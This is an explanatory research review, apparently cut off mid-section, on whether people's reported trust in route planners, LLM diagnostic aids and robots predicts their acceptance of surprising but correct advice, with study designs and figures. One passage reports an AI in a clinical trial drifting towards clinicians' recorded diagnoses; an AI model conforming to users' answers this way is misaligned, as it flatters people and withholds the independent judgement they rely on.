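# Does trust in an intelligent agent predict whether people accept its unexpected but correct recommendations?

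## The question and the terms needed to test it

Route planners, diagnostic aids, guide robots and chatbots all make recommendations that people are free to ignore. For decades researchers have asked people how much they trust such agents, partly in the hope that the answers would predict what people do. A driver might rate their car's route planner as trustworthy, but stay on the motorway when it recommends a string of farm lanes because the route looks wrong, even though the lanes would have been twenty minutes faster. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) uses almost the same case to point out that the trust people report can conflict with the trust they show in their actions.

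The question is whether drivers who rate the planner highly are more likely to take the lanes than drivers who rate it poorly. This is hard to test because researchers use "trust" to mean at least three different things and "reliance" to mean two, and because most of the recommendations people accept provide very little evidence about trust.

### Trust as an attitude, acceptance as a behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Both conditions matter, because a driver who knows the lanes are clear has no need to trust the planner, and a driver with all day to spare loses little if it is wrong. Acceptance is the behaviour of acting as the agent recommends, which an experimenter can observe without asking the driver anything. The trust score is a number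 that measures the attitude, based on a person's answers to a questionnaire or rating question.

Lee and See connect the two using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs (the planner has been right all month) shape an attitude, the attitude makes an intention more likely, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, so other factors can still affect what a person does. The person may be too busy to use the aid, think that using it takes more effort than it saves, or be confident in their own judgement.

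A rival definition is at least as popular. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control them, which is closer to an intention. Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile the two definitions by proposing that people weigh their attitude to the agent against the risk they perceive, and that this determines whether they are willing to follow it. "Perceived risk" is a slightly odd label here, since it covers everything the person expects to gain or lose without the agent. On this account, our driver may think well of the planner and still stay on the motorway because they think even more highly of that route.

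Defining trust as an attitude is safer for a test of prediction. If trust means following the agent, it predicts following by definition, and there is nothing to test. If trust means willingness to follow, the prediction can be tested, but the measure of trust already reflects much of what might separate attitude from action, such as how people weigh the risk.

People can report trust in a system and not use it, or call it untrustworthy and still let it change their minds, as Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) stress in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Mayer and colleagues had already explained that people may cooperate without trust because someone else would punish a betrayal, because nothing important is at stake, or because the other party's interests happen to match their own. For example, a delivery driver whose employer insists on the planner's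 route will follow it whatever they think of the planner. Measures of attitude and behaviour therefore can't substitute for each other, and Patton (2023) argues the same from the weak correlations between them in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*.

### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues name three grounds on which people judge someone trustworthy. Ability is skill within some particular domain. Benevolence is the apparent wish to do the truster good, beyond any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Their subject was people in organisations, and a route planner has no obvious principles or wishes, so Lee and See translate:

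- Ability becomes *performance*, or what the automation does and how reliably. For the planner: does it find fast roads?
- Integrity becomes *process*, or whether its way of working suits the situation. Does it use live traffic data, or last year's averages?
- Benevolence becomes *purpose*, or why its designers built it and whether the person is using it for that. Did they build it to get this driver to work quickly, or to spread traffic across the county?

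An unexpected recommendation can raise doubts on any of these grounds. One driver sees the lanes and thinks the map is out of date. Another suspects the planner is making them lose twenty minutes to reduce traffic on the motorway. A questionnaire that measures only perceived accuracy would detect the first doubt but not the second.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to study trust in machines, because real trust needs a trustee capable of goodwill, and machines have none. On their view, people merely rely on machines. Everett and colleagues reply that, even if this is right, whether people *treat* AI systems as things they can trust is a separate, psychological question. That seems enough for this report, which asks whether people's attitude might predict their behaviour.

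A single trust score can hide differences in what drivers trust the planner to do. Ability is specific to a domain, so a driver may trust the planner on motorways but not in farm country. Lee and See use *functional specificity* for the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions rather than to the system as a whole. A driver with high functional specificity may give the same overall rating as a driver with low functional specificity, who rates the planner the same for everything, but exclude from that rating the kind of route that is about to surprise them.

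The other complication is that some people trust more readily than others before they know anything about the agent. Mayer and colleagues call this a propensity to trust. *Trust in automation* (2015), a review of 101 papers, calls it dispositional trust and separates it from trust that comes from the situation or from experience with the system. Researchers need to measure this disposition separately, before people meet the agent. Otherwise, a high trust score might reflect a person's general readiness to trust as easily as their opinion of the agent.

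Trust is also different from finding an agent predictable, which matters a good deal when the topic is surprise. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Employees can predict this boss perfectly, and for that very reason they will not risk bringing bad news. The converse should hold too: a driver can trust a planner without being able to guess its next route. (If they could always guess it, they would hardly need the planner.)

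### Acting on an alert and relying on silence

Much of the older research concerns alarms, which can influence people even when silent. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting when the alert sounds, from *reliance*, which is taking no precautions as long as it stays silent. A driver complies by taking the next exit when the planner shows an accident ahead, and relies on the planner by no longer listening to the traffic news, on the assumption that it would have warned them of any trouble. At least in principle, false alarms give people a reason to comply less, and missed hazards give them a reason to rely less.

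*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) drew this distinction earlier, presenting compliance and reliance as possible dimensions of *trust*. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) prefer to use the terms only to describe behaviour, without implying a psychological cause, and they extend compliance from alarms to recommendations. Their usage suits a test of prediction better because it avoids the circularity already described. Here, "acceptance" means compliance in this extended sense. Patton uses *dependence* more broadly for any use of automation, including acting on alerts, relying on the absence of alerts, and leaving a self-driving system switched on.

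The vocabulary has since changed. In recent work on AI advice, such as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), "reliance" means acting on the advice, which is roughly what Meyer calls compliance. A finding that trust predicts "reliance" might therefore concern people who followed a recommendation or people who did nothing because no alarm went off. Only the first kind of finding helps answer whether people accept surprising advice.

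### Four kinds of recommendation

A recommendation is *unexpected* if, before the agent made it, the person thought it was unlikely to be right. It is *correct* if it serves the person's goal and *faulty* if it does not. The experimenter knows which it is, but the person does not know at the time. A recommendation can therefore be expected and correct, expected and faulty, unexpected and correct, or unexpected and faulty.

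| Recommendation | With the route planner | What acceptance reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, correct | The usual motorway, on a clear day | Little: the driver was going that way anyway |
| Expected, faulty | The usual motorway, with an accident ahead | Little: driver and planner share the mistake |
| Unexpected, correct | The lanes, which are faster today | The planner moved the driver, to the driver's benefit |
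| Unexpected, faulty | The lanes, which are slower today | The planner moved the driver, at the driver's cost |

Accepting expected advice reveals little about trust, because the person would probably have made the same choice without it. Suppose that a driver with no planner in the car would take the motorway on 95 mornings out of 100 and the lanes on two. A planner that recommends the motorway can change the driver's choice on at most five mornings, however much the driver trusts it, while one that recommends the lanes can change it on up to 98. Drivers who trust the planner and drivers who distrust it will therefore behave almost identically when it recommends the motorway, but could differ widely when it recommends the lanes.

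Definitions of compliance can build this comparison in. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* takes up one from research on clinical reminders, where compliance means

P(A | N and S) > P(A | N and no S).

Here A is the required action, N means the action is necessary, and S means a warning system is in use. Someone who would have acted anyway counts equally on both sides, so their action does not show compliance.

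Research on AI advice reaches the same place by another road. The experimenter first asks for the person's *initial judgement*, the answer they hold before seeing the recommendation, and then looks only at cases where the agent disagrees. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's level of reliance as

γ = Pr(final choice = agent's recommendation | agent's recommendation ≠ person's own),

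and hold that it has no definition where the two agree. This is the *switch rate*: the share of disagreements in which the person drops their initial judgement for the agent's. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, likewise refuse to infer reliance from agreement, since nobody can tell whether the person followed the agent or simply thought the same. Where an experiment never collects initial judgements, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates the room for change from a control group that decides without advice.

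Not everyone counts this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the competing schemes and describes a "traditional" one that scores every final decision, including agreements. This is a problem for a test of trust. If 80 of 100 recommendations are expected, a driver who accepts them all scores 100%, and a driver who rejects every unexpected one still scores 80%. Raees and Papangelis also raise the possibility that people rate an agent highly *because* it agrees with them. If so, drivers who think like the planner would have high trust scores and high rates of apparent acceptance, and the two would correlate even if the planner had never changed anyone's mind.

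Disagreement is still only a rough stand-in for surprise. Suppose the driver gives the motorway a 50% chance of being fastest, the ring road 45% and the lanes 5%. A recommendation to take the ring road would contradict their first choice but hardly surprise them, while a recommendation to take the lanes would be a surprise. A study that records only the driver's first choice can't distinguish these cases, so a test for surprise also needs to measure how probable the recommendation seemed beforehand.

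### Three questions that look like one

"Do people trust surprising advice?" could mean any of the following.

To test whether surprise lowers acceptance, an experimenter compares how often people accept expected and unexpected recommendations of equal quality. This comparison does not require a trust questionnaire.

In a test of whether surprise lowers trust, the trust score is the outcome. The experimenter compares scores after a surprising recommendation with scores after an unsurprising one, or with the same people's scores from before the surprising recommendation.

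*Does trust measured beforehand predict who accepts an unexpected but correct recommendation?* Here the trust score is the predictor, and the comparison is between people who all receive the same recommendation.

Even a clear answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Suppose 95 of 100 drivers take the motorway when the planner recommends it, but only 40 of 100 take the lanes when it recommends those. Surprise has clearly lowered acceptance, but these averages don't show whether trust predicts who accepts. If 30 of the 40 who took the lanes came from the more trusting half of drivers and 10 from the less trusting half, the trust score predicts acceptance rather well. If 20 came from each half, it doesn't predict acceptance at all.

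Measuring trust after the decision causes a similar confusion. If drivers rate the planner only at the end of the trip, those who rejected the lanes may rate it lower to match their choice, and those who took them may rate it higher because they got to work early. The ratings would then correlate with acceptance even if drivers' trust beforehand did not predict it.

A sound test needs a correct recommendation that people thought improbable and a faulty one that looks just as odd. Without the faulty one, the experimenter can't tell whether a high trust score identifies people with good judgement about the agent or people who will follow any recommendation it makes. These groups differ in *discrimination*, which is how much more often a person accepts correct recommendations than faulty ones. The experimenter measures trust before the surprise, using questions about this particular agent, and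 then compares each person's score with what that person did, analysing correct and faulty surprises separately. The experimenter must also explain the mismatches, such as drivers who trusted the route planner but stayed on the motorway, and drivers who doubted it but took the lanes it recommended. A low correlation alone can't show whether the questionnaire measured trust poorly, or measured it well but self-confidence, risk or an employer's orders overrode that trust.

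## Making a recommendation surprising while keeping it correct

Recommendations that look wrong to participants but are correct are hard to find, because people's expectations are usually fairly accurate. For example, most routes that drivers think are slow really are slow, and drivers already expect most of the fastest routes to be fast. Experimenters therefore need exceptions, where people in general, or one person on one occasion, are mistaken.

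The experimenter also has to decide what counts as correct before anyone takes part. Otherwise, they might call a recommendation correct because the people who followed it did well, when those people may just have been more skilled at the task. Some tasks have firmer standards than others. In a game with fixed rules, a computer can work out the best possible result. Exam questions have an answer key, and for medical images researchers often rely on agreement among specialists. For diet advice, the standard may be little more than the researchers' own reading of the evidence, and a participant who rejects the advice may just read the evidence differently.

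Researchers have surprised participants by contradicting their recorded judgements, beliefs most people hold, or habits picked up during the experiment.

| What the recommendation contradicts | With the route planner | Main cost | How to check the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded judgement | The driver writes down a route, then the planner shows another | Useful cases turn up by chance, and each person may have only a few | Ask how likely each route seemed, as well as which seemed best |
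| A common belief | Most drivers think farm lanes are always slower | Some participants don't share the belief | Ask a separate sample, or the participants themselves beforehand |
| A learned habit | The motorway is fastest for ten trips, then roadworks begin | Sessions are long, and the surprise fades with experience | See what people do without a recommendation |

### Contradicting a recorded judgement

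The simplest approach is to have a person answer a question, show them the agent's answer and let them revise their own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 physicians in dermatology, using 16 multiple-choice questions per physician. After answering each question, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a large language model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physician judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

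In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of these (64.3%, 95% confidence interval 56.9% to 71.4%).

Rates vary so much between and within studies that no single figure should be treated as the rate at which professionals accept correct but unexpected recommendations. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports the same measure for another professional dermatology task, where participants switched to correct advice only 10.0% of the time on average. In an art task for non-experts, they switched 30.6% of the time. Among Chanda and colleagues' physicians, the rate was 76.9% when they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer and 34.0% when they thought none did. This doesn't prove that the sources persuaded them, because a physician who already half suspected that CORA was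 right may have judged its sources more favorably.

The percentage also depends on which cases are counted. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and ended up wrong in 16% of all cases, a total that includes the many where examiner and AI agreed. Chanda and colleagues' physicians turned down 61 corrections, which is 8% of all their decisions but 36% of those in which they were wrong and CORA was right.

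The main drawback of this method is that it yields few useful cases per person. The 171 cases were spread over 46 physicians, or fewer than four each on average. A physician with three such cases can only have a switch rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is a very coarse measure to compare with a trust score. The best physicians make the fewest mistakes, so they contribute the fewest cases. Longer sessions help. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), each participant worked through 30 problems with an AI that was right on 71% or 64% of them.

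The experimenter also cannot control how surprising the disagreements are. People who get a question wrong were often unsure of their answer, so many of the useful cases may be only mildly surprising.

If the agent is a chatbot that can read the user's recorded judgement, it can drift towards that answer and remove the disagreement the experiment needs. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which clinicians worked with an AI on diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output 3% of the time when the AI gave its opinion first, and 48% of the time when it gave its opinion second. Experimenters can avoid this problem by recording the judgement where the agent can't see it, or by writing the recommendations in advance.

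Some researchers collect people's unaided and AI-assisted answers months apart. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images, then diagnosed them again three months later with an AI's prediction beside each image. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's prediction in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and their later diagnosis matched it in 395 of those (79.2%). Professors' later diagnoses matched the prediction less often (65.8%) than those of senior residents (84.0%) or junior residents (79.7%).

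The three-month gap makes clinicians less likely to repeat their first answer from memory. But it also means that the AI contradicted a judgement the clinician may no longer have held. Some clinicians would have changed their diagnosis anyway, and with only three options for the main diagnosis, a clinician who guessed afresh would match the AI a third of the time. Having some of the clinicians do the second reading without the AI would show how much to subtract from the 79.2%. The figure also includes the few images on which the AI was wrong.

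The control-group method in *Beyond AI advice* doesn't need a recorded judgement, so it avoids making drivers commit to an answer first, which might make them stubborn. Suppose that 60% of drivers without a planner avoid the lanes, compared with 45% of drivers whose planner recommends them. Out of every 100 drivers, the planner moved 15 of the 60 who would have avoided the lanes, so the acceptance rate is 25%. Because this rate is for the route as a whole, an experimenter can't compare it with one driver's trust score. They could only compare groups, such as more and less trusting drivers, and would have to measure trust in the control group too.

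### Contradicting a common belief

Experimenters can look for a false belief that most people hold, rather than wait for disagreements to turn up. They can then assign surprise at random by giving half of the participants advice that fits the belief and the other half advice that contradicts it.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, did this with 1,502 US adults. Participants read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. The advice came from a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, and each participant saw only one of these sources. Two of the conversations varied how intuitive the advice was:

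- In a low-risk scenario, someone wanted to lower their cholesterol. The intuitive advice was to eat less saturated fat. The counterintuitive advice endorsed full-fat dairy and cut carbohydrates instead.
- In a high-risk scenario, someone had chest discomfort. The intuitive advice was to seek emergency care at once. The counterintuitive advice was to treat it as acid reflux, because the person's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

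The researchers intended all of this advice to be accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave intuitive advice an average credibility of 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12. They also rated whether the fictional person should take the advice, from 1 (definitely no) to 4 (definitely yes), and the averages were 3.40 for intuitive advice and 3.12 for counterintuitive advice. Surprise lowered each rating by less than a tenth of the scale's range, and participants still leaned towards saying the person should follow the counterintuitive advice.

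The penalty for being counterintuitive was larger in the high-risk scenario than in the low-risk one, at 0.48 points against 0.20 for credibility and 0.41 against 0.16 for whether to take the advice. Landrum and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that people rely more on gut reactions when the stakes are high. But the counterintuitive advice about chest pain was also less cautious, so someone who thought it was probably right could still sensibly prefer the emergency room, given what could happen if it was wrong. With only one scenario at each level of risk, the experiment can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of caution.

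Participants rated the human nurse as more competent than either AI (5.60 out of 7, against 4.82 for the AI nurse and 4.88 for ChatGPT), and rated the nurse's advice as more credible overall. If trust in a source reduced people's resistance to surprising advice, being counterintuitive should have hurt the nurse's advice less than the AIs'. Landrum and colleagues found no sign of this, either for credibility (P = .45 for the interaction) or for whether to take the advice (P = .94). People seem to have rated advice slightly higher when it came from the nurse and slightly lower when it was counterintuitive, with the two effects roughly adding together.

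This compares sources, though, so it doesn't show whether *individuals* who trusted ChatGPT more were more willing to take its surprising advice. The experiment isn't set up to test that. Participants rated the source's competence and benevolence only after reading all the advice, so the advice may have affected the ratings. They also said what a fictional person should do instead of making their own decision, so being wrong had no consequences for them.

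Not everyone holds a common belief, so this method needs a check that the advice surprises participants. Some will have read that full-fat dairy is fine, and the "counterintuitive" advice won't surprise them. Landrum and colleagues chose their topics with a pilot study, but the main article reports no measure of how surprised participants were. If many of them were not surprised, the true penalty for surprise is larger than 0.28 or 0.34 points. An easy check is to ask participants, before showing them any advice, what they would tell the person with chest discomfort.

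### Contradicting a habit learned in the task

To avoid relying on participants' existing beliefs, an experimenter can teach them something that later stops being true. The best example is a game about managing a virtual kitchen in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021).

The player has to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. For each burger, someone must chop the meat, cook it and plate the burger, in that order. The player assigns these tasks to virtual workers with different skills. The chef cooks a burger in 4 steps, the sous-chef in 8 and the server in 12. Players have to discover these times for themselves.

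For two rounds the player has all three workers, and the best plan never lets the server cook. Then the chef goes on holiday, and the player manages four more rounds with only the sous-chef and the server. The best plan now takes 34 steps and has the slow server cook two of the four burgers. Sharing the cooking makes sense because the cooking alone would take the sous-chef 32 steps, with the server idle for much of that time. But it looks like bad advice to a player who has just learned not to let the server cook.

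#### How the researchers chose the tip

They first recorded 172 people playing without the experimental tips. They also trained a neural network to play well, and from it estimated the value of every possible move. An algorithm then chose the tip ρ that maximises

(1/k) Σᵢ Σₜ Q\*(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ ⊕ ρ).

Here k is the number of recorded games, sᵢₜ is the state of the kitchen at step t of game i, and aᵢₜ is what the player did. aᵢₜ ⊕ ρ is the action in the tip if the tip applies, and aᵢₜ otherwise. Q\*(s, a) is the score of a player who does a in state s and plays perfectly from then on. In effect, the algorithm substitutes each candidate tip into the recorded games wherever it applies and keeps the one that would save the most time.

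This is a fairly good general way to make recommendations that are both surprising and correct. The algorithm scores each tip by its consequences. Tips that repeat what people already do score low because they save no time, and so do tips that change people's habits without making a difference. The highest-scoring tip was "Server should cook twice".

#### What happened

The 1,011 participants in the main experiment were randomly assigned to four groups. One group saw the algorithm's tip in the last four rounds. Another saw "Server should cook once", the tip that earlier players had most often chosen from a list when asked what would help future players. A third saw "Sous-chef should plate twice", from a simpler algorithm that looked for frequent differences between what people did and the best plan. The control group saw no tip in these rounds. *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential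 decision-making*, by Lee and Sinchaisri, is the source of the adoption figures below.

| Tip | Share who followed it, across rounds | Average steps in final round | Share reaching 34 steps in final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server should cook twice | 24–48% | 37.1 | 19% |
| Server should cook once | 83–88% | 37.6 | under 1% |
| Sous-chef should plate twice | Relatively low | 38.4 | under 1% |
| None | – | 37.8 | under 1% |

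People were much less likely to follow the correct tip than the intuitive one, although following the correct tip was the only way to reach 34 steps. But the share of people who followed it roughly doubled over the four rounds. In an easier version of the game, where the chef never left, 24% of players found the best plan without a tip and 35% found it with one, so the algorithm's advice made the most difference where people were least likely to think of it themselves.

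Players in the control group, who never saw the intuitive tip, had the server cook once about as often as players who did see it. That tip therefore changed almost nothing, and the 83–88% mostly measures what people would have done anyway, not how persuasive the tip was. Since a player can't have the server cook both once and twice in the same round, few in the control group can have done what the algorithm recommended, so the surprising tip changed what many people did.

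#### What counts as correct in the kitchen

The kitchen has an exact standard of correctness, but even here "correct" is less simple than it looks. Lee and Sinchaisri point out that a player can finish in 35 steps with the server cooking only once. By the strict standard the human tip is faulty, but at its best it costs a single step. (That step was worth something to the players, because the bonus for a round fell from 75 cents to 35 cents when they missed 34.)

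"Sous-chef should plate twice" has the opposite problem. It is part of the best plan, but people who saw it did worse than people who saw no advice, probably because it is of little use without the rest of the plan. Researchers testing trust should therefore count a recommendation as correct only if it helps people who follow it and otherwise play as they normally would. If it doesn't, participants who reject it may be showing good judgement.

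#### What the kitchen can't show about trust

Bastani and colleagues did not measure trust, and participants did not know where the tips came from, so a player who ignored the advice may have had no opinion of the algorithm behind it. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri's *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* describes a small pilot in which some players saw the tip labelled as coming from an AI that had analysed past players' strategies, and others saw it without the label. The label made no significant difference to how many players followed the tip. But only 90 people completed the pilot, and with perhaps 45 in each group, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

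The design also lacks a faulty tip that looks as odd as the correct one. "Server should cook twice" is unexpected and correct, while "Server should cook once" is expected and, strictly speaking, faulty, so comparing the two can't measure how well players tell correct tips from faulty ones.

Teaching a habit also takes a lot of participants' time. The typical session lasted 27 minutes, and of the 1,965 people who started this version, only 1,011 completed it and passed the researchers' checks. The habit may also have been weaker than the researchers hoped, because after the chef left, they told players that the best strategy had changed. The surprise wears off as well, because players who try the tip in one round know more about it in the next, so their later decisions reflect learning as well as acceptance. The decision in the first round after the chef leaves is therefore the cleanest test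 of whether people accept surprising advice.

Still, the kitchen would be easy to adapt. Everyone, including the control group, saw a correct and fairly unsurprising tip ("Chef should never plate") in the first two rounds. To measure trust before the surprise, an experimenter could label the tips as coming from an AI, ask players after those two rounds how much they trust it, and then have the chef leave.

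### Why people didn't use the kitchen tip

Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of the 247 players who had seen "Server should cook twice" and compared them with what each player did. Some treated the tip as a rule and worked out a plan around it. Others took it as a hint to use the server more, without counting. A more sceptical group tried it as an experiment, and many ignored it at first.

The most common complaints were that the tip was counterintuitive, that it was hard to put into practice, and that trying it made things worse. The last complaint makes it harder to treat rejection as a sign of distrust. One player followed the tip in the first round after the chef left and took 41 steps, then went back to having the server cook once and finished each remaining round in 38. This player trusted the tip enough to try it and gave it up because of the result. Another player ignored the tip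 for two rounds, taking 38 steps in each, then tried it and reached the optimum of 34 steps two rounds in a row.

Several barriers had little to do with trust:

- *Not knowing how to carry it out.* The tip covers one part of a plan, and players had to invent the rest. Some tried and got lost along the way.
- *Unclear meaning.* One player asked, "Does chopping count as cooking?"
- *Losing count.* A player could mean to follow the tip and not notice that the server had cooked only once.
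- *Pay.* Experimenting with the tip could cost a player the bonus for that round.

All of these players would count as rejecting the recommendation, although some had accepted it and failed to carry it out. Lee and Sinchaisri tested how often players' actions differ from their intentions in a follow-up with 60 new players, who said before each of the last four rounds whether they intended to follow the tip. Intention did not correlate significantly with behaviour in the first two of those rounds, and correlated only modestly in the final two (r = 0.29 and 0.32).

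This puts a rough limit on how well a trust questionnaire could predict behaviour in the kitchen. Suppose that trust affects behaviour only through intention, as in Lee and See's sequence, and that trust and intention correlate at 0.5. Trust and behaviour would then correlate at about 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, and an experimenter would need around 300 participants for a good chance of detecting that correlation. With fewer, the experimenter might well find nothing and conclude that trust doesn't matter, when the real problem was that people couldn't carry out the advice.

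In the same follow-up, players who called the tip counterintuitive, difficult or harmful to their results were less likely to intend to follow it. The correlations were between −0.26 and −0.46 from the second of the four rounds onwards, but weak and not significant in the first round, before anyone had tried the tip. Players reported these barriers only after the game, so a bad experience with the tip may have affected how odd they remembered it seeming. Sixty people is also a small sample for the number of correlations the researchers examined.

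In a later experiment with 1,496 players, Bastani and colleagues tried to raise adoption by paying some players the maximum bonus if they followed the tip in the first two rounds after the chef left, regardless of their finishing time. In the final round, after the payments had stopped, adoption was 18% higher among these players than among those who saw only the tip, but they finished just 0.4 steps sooner on average. The payments increased adoption without giving players any obvious reason to trust the tip more, and following the tip was not enough to make them play well.

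It seems best to test trust with a recommendation that people can carry out in one step, such as choosing a route or a diagnosis. If this isn't possible, the experimenter should record separately whether people decided to follow the advice and whether they managed to follow it.

### Checking each person's surprise

Votes and control groups can show that a recommendation surprises people in general. For example, the earlier kitchen players could have voted for "Server should cook twice", but their top three choices were that the server should cook once (28%), that the server should never cook (24%) and that everyone should be kept busy (17%). To link trust scores to behaviour, researchers also need to know which players were surprised, because a trusting player who had already worked out the plan would look like someone who accepted a surprise.

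An experimenter can measure surprise directly by asking people for probabilities before the agent makes its recommendation. A driver could divide 100 points among the motorway, the ring road and the lanes according to how likely each is to be fastest. Asking about all three routes avoids revealing which one the planner will recommend, but it also brings the lanes to mind for drivers who might never have considered them. The experimenter can set a threshold in advance and count the lanes as unexpected only for drivers who gave them, say, fewer than 20 points.

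*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, uses probabilities of this kind and compares its results with data from professional radiologists. When the AI was fairly certain, radiologists revised their estimates more if its advice contradicted an extreme prior belief than if their prior belief was intermediate. People with extreme beliefs have further to move, so this does not necessarily mean that people accept surprising advice more readily. A driver whose estimate that the lanes are the better route rises from 5% to 40% still takes the motorway, while a driver whose estimate rises from 45% to 55% takes the lanes. An experimenter who wants to predict acceptance therefore has to record the final choice as well as the change in belief.

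It is also harder to say what counts as a contradiction when both the participant and the agent give probabilities. If a radiologist thinks that pneumonia is 90% likely and the AI estimates 70%, they disagree about the number but may well agree about the treatment. A recommendation to *do* something avoids this problem. It also lets the experimenter pick a faulty recommendation to which participants gave the same low probability as the correct one, so that both look equally suspicious.

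## Adding a faulty agent, and why people follow agents they do not trust

Suppose that two drivers, Asha and Tom, each accept 60% of the planner's correct surprises, but Asha also accepts 55% of its faulty ones and Tom only 15%. Asha takes the farm lanes slightly more often than not, whether or not they are faster that day, while Tom can often tell whether they are faster. An experimenter who showed them only correct surprises would miss this difference.

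Discrimination is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

D = P(accept | unexpected and correct) − P(accept | unexpected and faulty).

This comes to 5 percentage points for Asha and 45 for Tom. The table also includes a third driver, Priya, who accepts nearly everything. Each driver gets 20 unexpected recommendations that are correct and 20 that are faulty. A good route saves 20 minutes, and a bad one adds 20.

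| Driver | Correct surprises accepted | Faulty surprises accepted | D | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 5 points | 20 |
| Tom | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 45 points | 180 |
| Priya | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 points | 0 |

Priya would rank first in a test where every unexpected recommendation was correct, although following the planner's unexpected recommendations saves Priya no time overall. If Priya also had the highest trust score, the experimenter could truthfully report that trust predicts acceptance of unexpected but correct advice, even though Priya can't tell good advice from bad.

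A driver with high discrimination can still save less time than one who accepts every surprise. If 38 of the 40 surprises were correct, a driver who accepted them all would save 12 hours, and Tom would save seven and a half. The experimenter therefore needs to report D, both acceptance rates, and how often the agent was right.

There is no obvious reason for a trust score to predict how well people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Someone who rates a route planner before a trip has the same opinion of it whether it then suggests a good route or a bad one. To tell the routes apart, they need something that differs between them, such as brake lights up ahead or a feeling that their own first choice was a guess. We might therefore expect higher trust to raise acceptance of both good and bad routes.

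Measuring D precisely also takes many surprises per driver, because D combines the noise in two percentages. With five surprises of each kind, the standard error of one driver's D is around 30 points, and Asha would come out ahead of Tom about one time in six. With 20 of each kind, the standard error falls to about 15 points, and the experimenter would nearly always rank them correctly.

### Robots with a bad record

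An experimenter can let people watch the agent fail before it makes its surprising recommendation, or can make the recommendation itself bad. Only the second design lets the experimenter measure how well people distinguish good recommendations from bad ones, but the best-known robot experiments mostly used the first.

Paul Robinette's team at Georgia Tech ran the most famous of these, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Volunteers followed a robot to a meeting room, where they expected to read an article and answer questions about it. The robot took an efficient route for 13 people and a roundabout route for another 13, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by team member Wagner. Then artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. When people opened the door, they saw the robot with its emergency sign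 lit, pointing them towards an exit at the back of the building and away from a nearby doorway marked with exit signs. All 26 people followed the robot.

This result is alarming, but it is nearly useless for testing whether trust predicts acceptance, because all 13 people followed the robot and there were no refusers to compare them with. With a sample this small, the true rate at which people in general would follow a robot with a bad record could be as low as 75%.

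The robot's advice was also not clearly faulty, since the back exit was a real exit. It may not have been very surprising either, because someone who hasn't seen another way out has no initial judgement for the robot to contradict. Wagner notes that participants focused on the robot and that few noticed the exit sign. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022) write in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* that only a third noticed the doorway they had come in through.

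Some small follow-up trials came closer to testing bad advice. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. (This isn't quite the same as following the robot, since a person could also stand and wait.) Wagner lists follow-up conditions with only five and six participants. R&D World quotes Robinette as saying that just three of the 42 people in all the trials left by the marked exit. The researchers found only one way to stop people following, which was to have the robot make mistakes during the emergency itself, as they told readers in a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

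Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, measured trust as well as behaviour. Forty people came, one at a time, to a house where they were supposedly having lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so a robot greeted them. For some participants the robot worked properly. For others it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes drove off in the wrong direction. The robot then made four odd requests of participants in both groups: throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it supplied.

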